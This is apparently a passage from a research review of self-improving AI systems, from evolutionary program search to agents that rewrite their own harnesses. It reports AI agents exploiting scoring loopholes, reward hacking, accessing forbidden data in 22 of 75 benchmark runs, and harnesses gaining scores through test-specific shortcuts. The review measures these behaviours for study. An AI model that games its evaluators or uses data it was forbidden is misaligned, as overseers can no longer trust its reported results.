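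Only four of 140 runs reached 512. At a million programs per run, roughly FunSearch's scale, that is about 35 million programs for each success. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, tried to reduce this number by having the model describe the idea behind a heuristic in words before writing the code. Their system needed at most about 2,000 candidates to find a rule for packing items into bins that did better than FunSearch's.

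AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger models and can change whole programs of several hundred lines. It often needs only thousands of candidates. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

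AlphaEvolve's developers also repeated two of their searches with parts of the system removed. One version always started from the original program instead of building on earlier results, another left out the background information about the problem, and a third used only a small language model. All did worse than the full system. So the stored candidates helped, but so did the quality of the language model, which AlphaEvolve did not produce.

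A later study by four mathematicians and computer scientists, including Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. The system usually matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it. It was also good at finding loopholes in the scoring, so the researchers had to write their evaluators carefully.

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that its own search procedure stays fixed. It came closest to improving itself when it sped up one component of training for Gemini, the family of models that proposes its changes. The component ran 23 per cent faster, but this shortened training by only 1 per cent, so the feedback was real but very small.

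### Planning heuristics that beat hand-built ones

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, such as delivering every parcel in a city. Its heuristic estimates how far each situation is from the goal, and the planner explores the most promising situations first. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used language models to evolve heuristics for planning problems of any kind. Such heuristics are closer to Lenat's aim than a rule for packing bins is, because they have to work in fields they were not designed for.

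Half of their runs started with FF, a strong heuristic from 2001. FF solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo earlier progress, and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate. The other runs started with a "blind" heuristic that gives almost no guidance. Each run made 320 attempts. The evaluator tried every working candidate on up to 100 training problems and scored it on how many it solved and how fast. Gestrin and Seipp then tested the results on 720 problems from eight new fields.

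| Heuristic | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Evolved from the blind heuristic, a variant of FF | 368 |
| Best of 19 hand-built heuristics | 352 |
| Evolved from FF | 352 |
| FF itself | 350 |
| Evolved from the blind heuristic, new design | 333 |
| Evolved from the blind heuristic, highest training score | 306 |

The winner solved 16 more problems than its best hand-built rival. Gestrin and Seipp highlighted it because of its test results, so those results may slightly overstate its performance, although the best of 19 rivals has a similar advantage. They also note that the last few problems are much harder than the typical one.

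The prompts in the winning run did not include FF, so the language models must have learned it in training. In this experiment, the search beat the experts' heuristics by refining FF, one of their own, with corrections such as a penalty when several actions in the simplified plan change the same thing. Gestrin and Seipp believe the last two heuristics in the table use new designs, but these heuristics solved fewer problems than several hand-built ones.

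The hit rate depends on what counts as a useful step. The runs made 6,982 calls to language models, and 1,874 of them, or 27 per cent, produced a heuristic with an improved score. Only 103 calls, about one in 68, contributed to the ancestry of any run's best heuristic. The calls cost about $440 in total, so a low hit rate was affordable.

Improvements became rarer towards the end of the runs but did not stop. The best scores followed S-shaped curves towards a level just above 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. Some of the decline occurred because the researchers ran out of credit for the language models partway through and had to finish on busier computers, which lowered scores that depended on speed. The curves suggest either a ceiling or a severe slowdown, but 320 attempts are too few to tell which.

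### A program that receives itself as input

A better proposer can still work within a fixed procedure. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) suggests that this is a major reason self-improving agents stall. An agent that always diagnoses its failures the same way will keep missing those that need a different diagnosis. The paper therefore separates an agent's score from its "meta-productivity", the rate at which it generates stronger descendants.

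The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), introduced by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to improve the search procedure itself. It starts with an improver, a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP scores an improver by having it improve programs for a set of tasks and averaging the scores of the resulting programs.

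STOP then runs the improver on its own code to produce a second improver, which then runs on its own code, and so on. An inner loop works on tasks, and an outer loop changes the system that runs the inner loop, but not the language model. With GPT-4, the outer loop produced improvers that used known search methods, such as keeping a population of solutions or accepting some worse solutions early on.

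Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, notes that STOP's average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The loop can lower performance because a poor improver writes the next improver, and tests on a few tasks may not reveal the damage. Giving a program access to its own code was therefore not enough, as was already clear from EURISKO. The proposer also had to be good enough at the start, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's threshold. STOP ran for too few iterations to show whether GPT-4's gains would have continued.

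As Liu and colleagues warn, better results do not prove that the improver has become better. A later improver may start from a better program. A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same starting program and budget.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports a test of this kind, in which the original improver raised a system's average score by 4.9 points and a rewritten one raised the same system's score by 7.2. This is good evidence that rewriting an improver can help, but it comes from one system and one budget. The rewritten improver took larger steps but searched in the same places. Over five rounds, rewriting made scores level off later and at a higher level, but the gains still shrank.

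### Archives and stepping stones

A greedy search keeps only the incumbent, the best version found so far, so it can discard a version that scores badly now but would lead to a much better one. For example, a coding agent might gain a tool for reading error logs before it has instructions for using it. The tool takes up time and lowers the score, but with the right instructions the agent would score higher than any earlier version.

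An archive avoids this by storing earlier versions, including inferior ones, so the search can branch from them later. Suppose an improvement needs two changes, each of which makes the program worse without the other, and each change appears in one proposal in 100. A greedy search has to find both in the same proposal, which takes about 10,000 proposals. An archive can store a version with the first change after about 100 proposals. If the search returns to that version one time in ten, finding the second change takes about 1,000 more.

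The archive helps only if the rule for choosing which version to build on picks the right one often enough. If the search were equally likely to choose any of 1,000 stored versions, the second change would take about 100,000 proposals, and the greedy search would be ten times faster.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, has such a rule. It picks a parent from the archive, and the parent changes its own code in response to its failures on programming tasks. The resulting child is tested on the same kind of tasks and enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

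The chance of choosing a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. If a is its score from 0 to 1 and n is its number of working children, then its weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance is its weight divided by the total for the archive. The table applies this rule to an invented archive of four agents.

| Score | Children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
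|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 9 | 0.050 | 14 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 1 | 0.134 | 38 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 0.119 | 34 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0 | 0.047 | 14 per cent |

The best agent has already been chosen many times, so the search is now no more likely to choose it than the worst one. If the worst agent produced a good child, that child would start with a high score and no children, so the search would soon choose it.

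*Darwin Godel Machine* reports that over 80 iterations the agent's success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a greedy search would have discarded them.

The researchers also tested the system with each of its two main features removed in turn. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the harness could not help with later changes, and progress stopped early. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest agent, and it hardly improved. Both features mattered in these runs, but always building on the latest agent is a weak alternative to the archive because a single bad change affects every later agent.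 Comparing the archive with a search that always built on the best agent would be a harder test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0 per cent is also close to the 53.0 per cent that OpenHands, an openly available agent built by people, achieved on the same test. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a very basic harness, so much of its progress may have come from adding features that good coding agents already had. Discovering those features without being told which ones to add is impressive, but catching up with existing designs is easier than improving on them.

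The rule for choosing parents is also in some doubt, because *Huxley-Gödel Machine* finds that an agent's test score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. *Hyperagents* (2026) instead extends the original system by letting it change more of its own improvement process.

The planning experiment also used an archive, which sorted heuristics by how informative and how fast they were and kept the best in each cell of a four-by-four grid. A slow but informative heuristic competed only with similar ones, so it could survive even if a faster one had a better overall score. The experiment used three of these grids, which occasionally exchanged their best programs.

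Gestrin and Seipp did not test the search without its archive, but they found that a weak starting point could be an advantage. Three of the nine runs that started with the blind heuristic finished with higher scores than every run that started with FF. The blind runs also varied more, with final scores from 0.528 to 0.606, against 0.543 to 0.586 for FF. One plausible explanation is that a search that starts with a strong program spends its time on small refinements, while one that starts with almost nothing has to try several approaches. There were too few runs to establish this.

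In *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, Yu, Yang and Fan (2026) measure variety differently, by comparing heuristics' scores on each training problem. Two heuristics with the same average count as different if they succeed on different problems. The system favors combining parents that are both good and different. It beat earlier methods on four practical problems, including airline crew scheduling. Greater variety may not be the only reason, because the system also gave the language model more detailed feedback and evolved two parts of each algorithm together.

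### Meta^n and the value of greater depth

If rewriting an improver helps, rewriting whatever rewrites the improver might help too, and so on. But a system that can change everything may break the part it needs for further changes, as EURISKO did when it edited its control code. According to the summary of *Meta^n*, self-editing systems therefore leave part of themselves unchanged, which limits them to about two levels in practice.

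Zae Myung Kim and colleagues designed Meta^n in 2026 to avoid this limit by using one fixed operation, Ω (omega). Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) explains that the first layer is an ordinary agent that tries to solve the tasks. Ω reads the agent's code and the records of its attempts, then writes a second layer containing advice and reusable functions. It then reads the records and code of both layers to write a third. Ω never changes, so it cannot damage itself, but it has more records and code to work from each time. The process ends when another layer no longer improves the results.

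Meta^n beat earlier self-improving agents on all eight groups of tests, with two different language models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it was the only one of these agents to score above zero, though the strongest models can now solve most of the puzzles without it. Envisioning also reports that most of the benefit of adding layers came from the information each layer passed to the next.

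These comparisons show that Meta^n works well, but not that it benefits from many layers. In *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Meta^n's public code on six optimisation tasks and recorded the score at each depth. They also ran a version that chose more carefully which records to keep for the next layer. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

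| Depth | Meta^n | Meta^n with better-chosen records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.807 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.861 |
| 5 | – | 0.855 |

Meta^n was supposed to go beyond two levels, but in both versions the whole gain came from the second layer. Better records raised the score by another 0.053, while additional layers added nothing. These results come from one run of each version with one model, so deeper layers may still help elsewhere.

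The records grow with each layer, but a language model can read only a limited amount at once, so the Meta^n code cuts them down to a fixed size before each use of Ω. The choice of records matters so much because this cut can remove a lesson from an early layer. More experience therefore does not necessarily give Ω more information.

Runs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro show the effect. The ordinary version refined its solution to a packing problem round after round, while the version with better-chosen records moved on to scheduling aircraft landings. By the fifth round, the second version had combined a rough search for the order of the planes with an exact calculation of their landing times. It scored 92.8 per cent on new landing problems, against 83.9 for the ordinary version. The average gain over all six tasks was only 1.4 points, and Wang and colleagues ran just one search of each kind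 per model.

### What the loop adds to the language model

In most of these systems, the outer loop changes a program or a harness but not the language model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a fixed model limits what any harness can achieve. If they are right, a better archive cannot remove that limit. They argue that the limit also applies to teams of agents with fixed models, even when each agent has its own tools and instructions.

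Some evidence suggests that the results depend mostly on the model. STOP needed GPT-4, AlphaEvolve did worse with a small model, and the winning planning heuristic was a variant of one the models had already learned. Xie adds that evolving a harness does not consistently beat using more computing on each task, for instance to generate several answers and select one. Comparing an evolved agent only with its starting point can hide this, because the search used a great deal of computing that the original agent never had.

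The planning experiment offers some evidence against this view. Gestrin and Seipp varied how much the models reasoned before writing code, as a rough substitute for using stronger or weaker models. More reasoning raised the share of heuristics that worked at the first attempt from 73 to 83 per cent, but the working ones were no better. The search procedure and luck affected the final result more than the amount of reasoning did. But a model that reasons for longer still has the same knowledge, so this does not show what a stronger model would do.

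All these successes also needed a score that a computer could calculate quickly and repeatedly. A search can run through 35 million failures when each test consists of counting points, but not when each test is a drug trial. Even such a score can mislead. The planning heuristic with the highest training score, 0.64, solved only 306 of the 720 test problems, 62 fewer than the winner.

Knowledgeable proposers tend to settle on a familiar approach. Turing Post, a newsletter, describes an experiment by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in which agents trained other language models. Over 1,338 attempts, the agents raised average test scores from 10.4 to 23.0 per cent. They were good at preparing data, adjusting settings and repairing failed runs, but they tried a different training strategy in only about 2 per cent of cases.

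Memory, stored skills and feedback made the agents better at carrying out a plan, and raised scores on one programming test from 41.4 to 62.8 per cent, but the agents still rarely changed the plan. Advice from people influenced the agents' first strategy but had little effect after that. Two to eight times as much computing helped on the easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest. This suggests that on the hardest tasks the agents had stopped producing useful results, rather than just slowed down.

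## Whether agents that rewrite themselves keep improving

Modern self-rewriting agents are easier to study than EURISKO was, because researchers can record every proposal, repeat the search and replace one component at a time. Their experiments help answer whether gains continue after the first few and whether an improved agent is also better at making improvements. An agent can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at making improvements, for example when a separate program that never changes writes all of them.

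| Explanation of the stalls | Should gains continue? | Should an improved agent be a better improver? |
|---|---|---|
| The language stops fitting | Only while the agent adds parts that later rewrites can use | Yes, if it has added such parts |
| People supplied the judgement and knowledge | Yes, until the agent has used up what its language model knows | Hardly, if the model stays the same |
| Each improvement brings too little further improvement | Yes, but in smaller or rarer steps | A little, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty |
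| The evaluator is the limit | Only while the evaluator can detect them | Only if it also becomes a better judge |
| Better proposals and archives keep the search going | Yes | Yes, if it can change how it makes improvements |

Four of the five explanations predict an eventual slowdown, so observing a slowdown does little to show which is right. It is more informative to check whether the gains carry over to new tasks and what happens when an improved agent takes over the search.

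### Seven accepted rewrites out of 99

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at Weco AI. In its inner loop, an agent receives working code and edits it to raise a public score, the only score it sees, until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It then submits one solution, which the evaluator scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over many tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if it gets a higher grade.

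AIDE²'s outer loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. It accepted seven, or about one in 14, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, it accepted two and four rewrites.

So the gains continued after the first, but the agent in the outer loop never changed. It was Weco's human-built agent, and it used a more capable language model than the agents it was rewriting. The improved agents did not make any of the later improvements, so feedback gain did not contribute to this result. The run shows that a fixed improver can find several improvements in a row, each building on the last.

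The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final one divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries its best solution under a different strategy in case the current one has stopped producing improvements. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One addition, a rule meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that scored well by luck, never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it on later runs. They do not know which of the other parts matter.

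Srikanth and colleagues evaluated the agents on four benchmarks that the run had not used, to check that AIDE² had not just learned its own tests. Higher scores are better, and ± values are standard errors.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning competitions | Research code | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
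| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The improvements carried over to all four, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. But most of the gain came by step 47. After that, AIDE² accepted two more rewrites, but only the contest score clearly rose. Improvement may have slowed, or the later rewrites may have suited the grading tasks better than new tasks.

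The harness also helped other language models. With the final harness and a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash, the cheap model used in the inner loop, scored 1,858 on the programming contests, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original harness. A fixed model may limit what a harness can achieve, but the original harness left a good deal of room for improvement on these contests. It left less on the machine learning competitions, where the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

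Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The agents wrote small programs for graphics chips and tried to make them run fast in an isolated test. The researchers then used each program in a real training run. They counted it as reward hacking if it had looked more than 2 per cent faster in the test but crashed or kept less than half of the speed-up in the training run. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 39 per cent at step 47 and 32 per cent at step 85. These percentages are rough because there were only 38 cases, but they fell, whereas EURISKO's experience with H59 might suggest that they would rise.

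The private grade is a plausible reason for this. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score but lost on the private one. AIDE² would have accepted and built on these rewrites if it had judged them by the public score. This supports the view that the evaluator matters a great deal, but it shows that a fairly simple precaution like a private grade can help.

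### How many improvements luck would produce

The number of accepted steps falls from five in the first half of the run to two in the second. A search with no direction would show the same pattern, so the decline doesn't by itself show that the search was running into difficulty. Srikanth and colleagues do not compare their run with chance, and the calculation below is not theirs.

Suppose that the original agent and the 99 rewrites were 100 independent draws from one distribution, with no ties and no learning. The best of the first k draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the latest draw sets a new record with probability 1/k. This is 1/2 for the second draw, 1/3 for the third and 1/100 for the last. The expected number of new records after the first draw is

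1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

| Part of the run | New records expected by luck | Rewrites AIDE² accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First 49 proposals | 3.5 | 5 |
| Last 50 proposals | 0.7 | 2 |
| All 99 proposals | 4.2 | 7 |

If the quality of proposals stayed constant, the best score so far would still climb quickly and then flatten. Half of such runs would set no record in the last 50 of their 100 draws, and continuing to 1,000 draws would add only about 2.3 more records on average. So a flattening curve of best scores is not, by itself, evidence that a proposer has got worse or that a search is approaching a ceiling.

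Seven acceptances are not strong evidence of the opposite either, since about 11 per cent of random runs would have seven or more. The three runs average 4.3 acceptances, which is almost exactly what chance would produce if the two further runs were the same length.

This doesn't mean that AIDE² was drawing at random. Each rewrite edits the incumbent, so it inherits earlier improvements, and the agent in the outer loop can learn from past grades. The original agent was also deliberately simple, so it was easier to beat than a typical draw. These advantages should produce more records than luck would. But most changes to a program that works well make it worse, and the incumbent may have won its place through a lucky grade that the next candidate has to beat. Both effects reduce the number of records.

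Some of the recorded improvements may be due to chance. The seven accepted steps raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. If no rewrite had changed anything and the grades had varied only by chance, AIDE² would still have recorded about four improvements. The tests on new benchmarks rule out chance as the explanation for the run's overall improvement, but not for any particular step.

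The grades of all the candidates, in order, would help separate these cases. The average grade should rise along with the incumbent's if improvements accumulate, but stay about the same if the candidates are independent draws. In the published examples, several rejected rewrites scored about 0.75, far above the original agent's 0.703, which hints at accumulation. But the researchers picked these examples from three runs, so they are not a fair sample. Regrading each accepted agent several times would show which steps were real improvements. The best control would be a run in which all 99 proposals edit the original agent. If the best of those did as well as AIDE²'s final agent, building on earlier improvements would have added nothing.

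### Large first gains and small later ones

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper decline. The study had five language models act as AI researchers and improve a small agent in fields such as software repair and customer support. Each researcher had 24 hours and four GPUs, and could retrain the agent's model, rewrite its harness or do both. Each could test candidate agents on a selection set whose tasks it could not see. The study then scored its final choice on separate test tasks.

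The strongest researcher, GPT-6 Astra, raised the average test score from 1.1 to 31.2 per cent. A reference agent, made from an instruction-tuned version of the same model and a better harness, scored 37.4 per cent. In runs that improved on the starting agent, the first candidate typically accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain, and the first rise was the largest in 25 of 28 such runs. These 28 exclude runs with confirmed cheating, which was common. Of the 75 main runs, 22 accessed forbidden data.

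Part of this decline comes from the set-up. The starting agent solved almost nothing, often because it could not write its actions in the required format. Correcting the format lets the model use abilities it already had, a gain that can only happen once. The "first candidate" also includes everything the researcher did before its first check against the selection set, which could be many separate changes. AIDE² started with a competent agent and graded every proposal separately, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

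Xiao and colleagues compared their runs with chance by shuffling the order of the candidates within each run and counting how often a new best appeared. This is better than assuming independent draws from some distribution, because it uses the run's own scores. They looked at runs with at least five candidates and divided the work after the first candidate into halves. In the first half, candidates set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs. In the second half they did not, and the share that set a new best fell by more than half. So feedback from earlier candidates seems to have helped for a while, after which new bests appeared no more often than by chance.

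One reason is that later improvements can undo earlier ones. In one of Astra's runs, retraining the model let the agent solve five more of the 51 selection tasks. Astra then improved the harness, and with the new harness the retrained model solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one. Astra had to retrain it on examples from the new harness to get back to a gain of four. The same thing happened on a larger scale when Xiao and colleagues switched 35 agents with retrained models to the reference harness. Their average score fell from 19.8 to 2.6 per cent, although the same change raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 30.2 to 37.8 per cent.

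If each round spends some of its work repairing what the last improvement broke, each improvement brings less further improvement, even when good ideas are still plentiful. This gives the feedback argument a mechanism it previously lacked. EURISKO's rules were also closely coupled, which may be why its changes to its own control code did so much damage.

The weaker researchers had a different problem. They seldom drew the obvious conclusion from a failure. Qwen3.8-max found that its retrained model was no better than the original at working in a computer terminal. It decided it had too little data, so it made more and trained again, which didn't help. Astra tried retraining once on the same tasks, saw the score fall and worked on the harness instead. Like the agents in the Tsinghua experiment, Qwen could carry out every step of the research but rarely changed its strategy.

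*Evo-Bench* (2026) gave two language models 24, 36 and 48 hours to improve harnesses, and both got better overall scores with each increase. One improved steadily, while the other's validation score levelled off after 36 hours. Three budgets are too few to show the shape of the curve, but a search that seems to have stopped improving after a day may only have slowed down.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

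Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a much simpler loop. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. It can run about 100 experiments overnight. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent does not edit them or its own code. The loop therefore tests only how long a well-informed proposer can keep finding improvements when the evaluator is fast and precise.

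According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent. If the experiments were independent draws, we would expect only about six new records. So if each of the 20 improvements was a new best when the agent found it, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the improvements must have built on one another. The result on the larger model also suggests that most of them were real, although Karpathy has reported that at least one apparent gain in these experiments did not reproduce.

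The records for *nanochat*, Karpathy's code for training small models, help show how large these gains were. They measure how long a machine with eight graphics chips takes to train a model as capable as GPT-2, from 2019.

| Record | Hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.04 | – |
| Early February, lower-precision arithmetic | 2.91 | 4 per cent |
| February, larger batches of training data | 2.76 | 5 per cent |
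| March, different training data | 2.02 | 27 per cent |
| First round of autoresearch | about 1.80 | 11 per cent |
| Second round of autoresearch | 1.65 | 8 per cent |

The gains from people's changes grew because the last one was a different kind of change. The published version of autoresearch does not let the agent edit the data preparation, so the agent could not have found a change like the one in March. A search that can change only part of a system may run out of useful changes there while the biggest improvements remain in the other part.

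Before the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a similar project by other people. It then proposed changes to the model's design as well as to settings, and some of the design changes helped. This makes it hard to say how far the agent would have got without outside ideas.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, reached a similar conclusion from about 10,000 runs in a related contest to train a small model efficiently. Its agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new records by people to keep improving. This supports a modern version of the view that the gains came from human knowledge. The agents no longer need someone to remove their bad rules every 12 hours, as EURISKO did, but they still rely on what people have recently discovered. Stronger models may not have this limitation, since the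 AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a completely new construction.

### Gains from extra attempts and from shortcuts

Rewriting a harness takes a lot of computing, which an agent could instead spend on trying a task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Each method had a budget of five rounds. The table shows average success rates for three language models, first when the agents had to judge their own work and then when they could run the task's tests.

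| Method | Agents judge themselves | Agents can run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 per cent | 67.6 per cent |
| Five separate attempts, choosing one | 72.3 per cent | 82.0 per cent |
| Revising one answer repeatedly | 69.3 per cent | 76.9 per cent |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4 per cent | 69.7 per cent |
| Rewriting the harness for each task | 71.8 per cent | 75.5 per cent |

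Making five separate attempts beat both kinds of rewriting. The right-hand column is slightly unfair to harness rewriting, because choosing the best of five attempts works this well only when someone has already written a test for the task. A better harness could also help on new tasks that have no tests. Wang and colleagues checked this by rewriting the harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on another 10 and trying it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2 per cent with both the original and the rewritten harness.

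Rewriting did help in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could change its memory, skills and tools as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools such as one for comparing two frames of a game, which, like a new word, makes later steps easier to express. In a second set of games, rewriting raised average scores by 13 and 8.5 per cent.

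Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness could help little on Terminal-Bench because agents can solve most of the solvable tasks with basic tools. The games, by contrast, gave agents a lot to learn and frequent feedback. But the agents adapted to one game at a time, so the result does not show that they became better in general.

A harness can also raise its score by exploiting peculiarities of the test. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled every such shortcut they could find in rewritten harnesses to measure how much of the gain from rewriting came from them. They also gave the original harnesses as much computing as the rewritten ones used, to measure how much came from extra computing. In 21 cases with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for 54 per cent of it on average and extra computing for 14 per cent. The remaining 32 per cent is an upper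 limit on improvements that might be useful elsewhere, because some shortcuts probably went undetected.

In the most extreme case, a harness for ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task without using the language model. It contained fixed recipes for each type of task and a table of where 47 kinds of object were likely to be. A search like this ends with a perfect score, so the evaluator can't measure any further improvement, and the resulting harness is of little use in any other house. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its own harness and gained 48.6 points on a mathematics test, all of it from shortcuts.

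The results for software repair were more encouraging. Most of the gains remained after Ding and colleagues removed the shortcuts and accounted for extra computing, but two of the five improved harnesses did worse than the originals on new repair tasks.

RSEA, an agent from 2026, keeps a written strategy, a set of skills and a playbook, and rewrites all three after each round of tasks. To guard against harmful rewrites, it accepts the new version only if it does no worse than the old one on a separate set of tasks. RSEA solved 69.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, against 64.6 per cent for an agent that rewrote nothing, and it never did significantly worse than that agent on any of four benchmarks. Another system, which edits its notes without such a check, did slightly better on ALFWorld but scored only 0.14 in a simulated online shop, where the agent without notes scored 0.43.

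A check like this stops the agent from getting worse, but it cannot produce better proposals. If every proposal fails the check, the agent stays as it is.

These results mean that a rising score on the tasks used in the search is weak evidence of continued improvement. They do not account for the findings of AIDE², because AIDE² gave every agent the same budget and tested the final one on new problems.

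### Whether an improved agent is a better improver

In most of these experiments, the improved agent never has to improve anything itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested what happens when it does, in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop, where it tried to improve a copy of itself. For comparison, the human-built agent tried to improve the same copy. Each made three runs of 50 steps.

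The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

The final grades might not have shown a difference even with more runs. The original search, which used the human-built agent throughout, had also ended at 0.778. If about 0.78 is close to the highest grade these agents can get with this language model, a good improver and a mediocre one would finish at the same level, and the number of steps needed to get there would be the better measure.

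To find out whether the loop could start to accelerate, Srikanth and colleagues compared the improved agent with the human-built agent that had produced it. But the agent from step 47 could be a much better improver than its own ancestor, the original AIDE² agent, and still only equal the human-built one. Nobody has reported how the original agent would have done in the outer loop.

"Huxley-Gödel Machine" found that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how good its rewritten descendants will be. Its system therefore chooses which agent to build on by how well each one's descendants have done, and it found better agents with less computing. This suggests that AIDE²'s greedy outer loop may pass over agents that would have led to better ones.

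A descendant's score is an imperfect measure of an agent's ability to make improvements, though, because descendants also inherit the agent's code. A cleaner test is how well the agent improves something it did not write.

Hyperagents tested something closer to this, using agents that can rewrite their own improvement procedure. It moved agents that had evolved in some fields to a different one and measured how well they could produce better agents there. The changes to the improvement procedure, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking the performance of earlier versions, were still useful in the new field. This is better evidence than a rising task score, because knowledge of the old tasks would have helped little. The MetaRSI test, in which a rewritten improver beat the original, supports the same conclusion.

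Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, studied agents that attempt each task only once and keep a playbook of lessons for later tasks. The component that writes the playbook normally doesn't remember how its earlier edits turned out. Hu tried two versions that did remember, and neither was reliably better. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

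Hu then examined 74 of the tasks that agents failed most often on a harder benchmark. All 74 tasks were flawed, and only 35 also showed a clear mistake by the agent. Flaws are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole, since these tasks were among the most frequently failed. But an agent that tries to learn from such failures will often learn the wrong lesson, and a component that remembers more of them may perform no better.

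So an improved agent is sometimes better at making further improvements, at least over a step or two. None of these tests shows whether the effect is large enough to keep a search going.

### An experiment that could decide it

A more decisive test could compare three existing AIDE² agents, the original and those from steps 47 and 85. Each would try to improve the same set of simple agents, none of which it had written or descended from, using the same language model and the same spending limit. The researchers would score the results on tasks not used in the search and record how many proposals each improver needed to reach a fixed score. If the later agents did better, that would show that self-improvement had made them better at improving other agents.

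This would take many more than three runs per agent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between runs would require about 16 runs for each improver. Detecting a difference half that size would require about 63. Since 99 proposals took eight days, a run of 50 would take about four days, though the runs could be done in parallel.

The researchers could then test for sustained feedback by running two chains of improvement from the same start. The original agent would run the outer loop throughout one chain, while in the other each new agent would take over the loop from the one before. Suppose the first generation gains 10 points, and further improvements become twice as hard to find with each generation.

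| Generation | Original agent stays in charge | Each new agent is a 1.2 times better improver | Each new agent is a 2.2 times better improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 5 points | 6 points | 11 points |
| Third | 2.5 points | 3.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Fourth | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 13.3 points |
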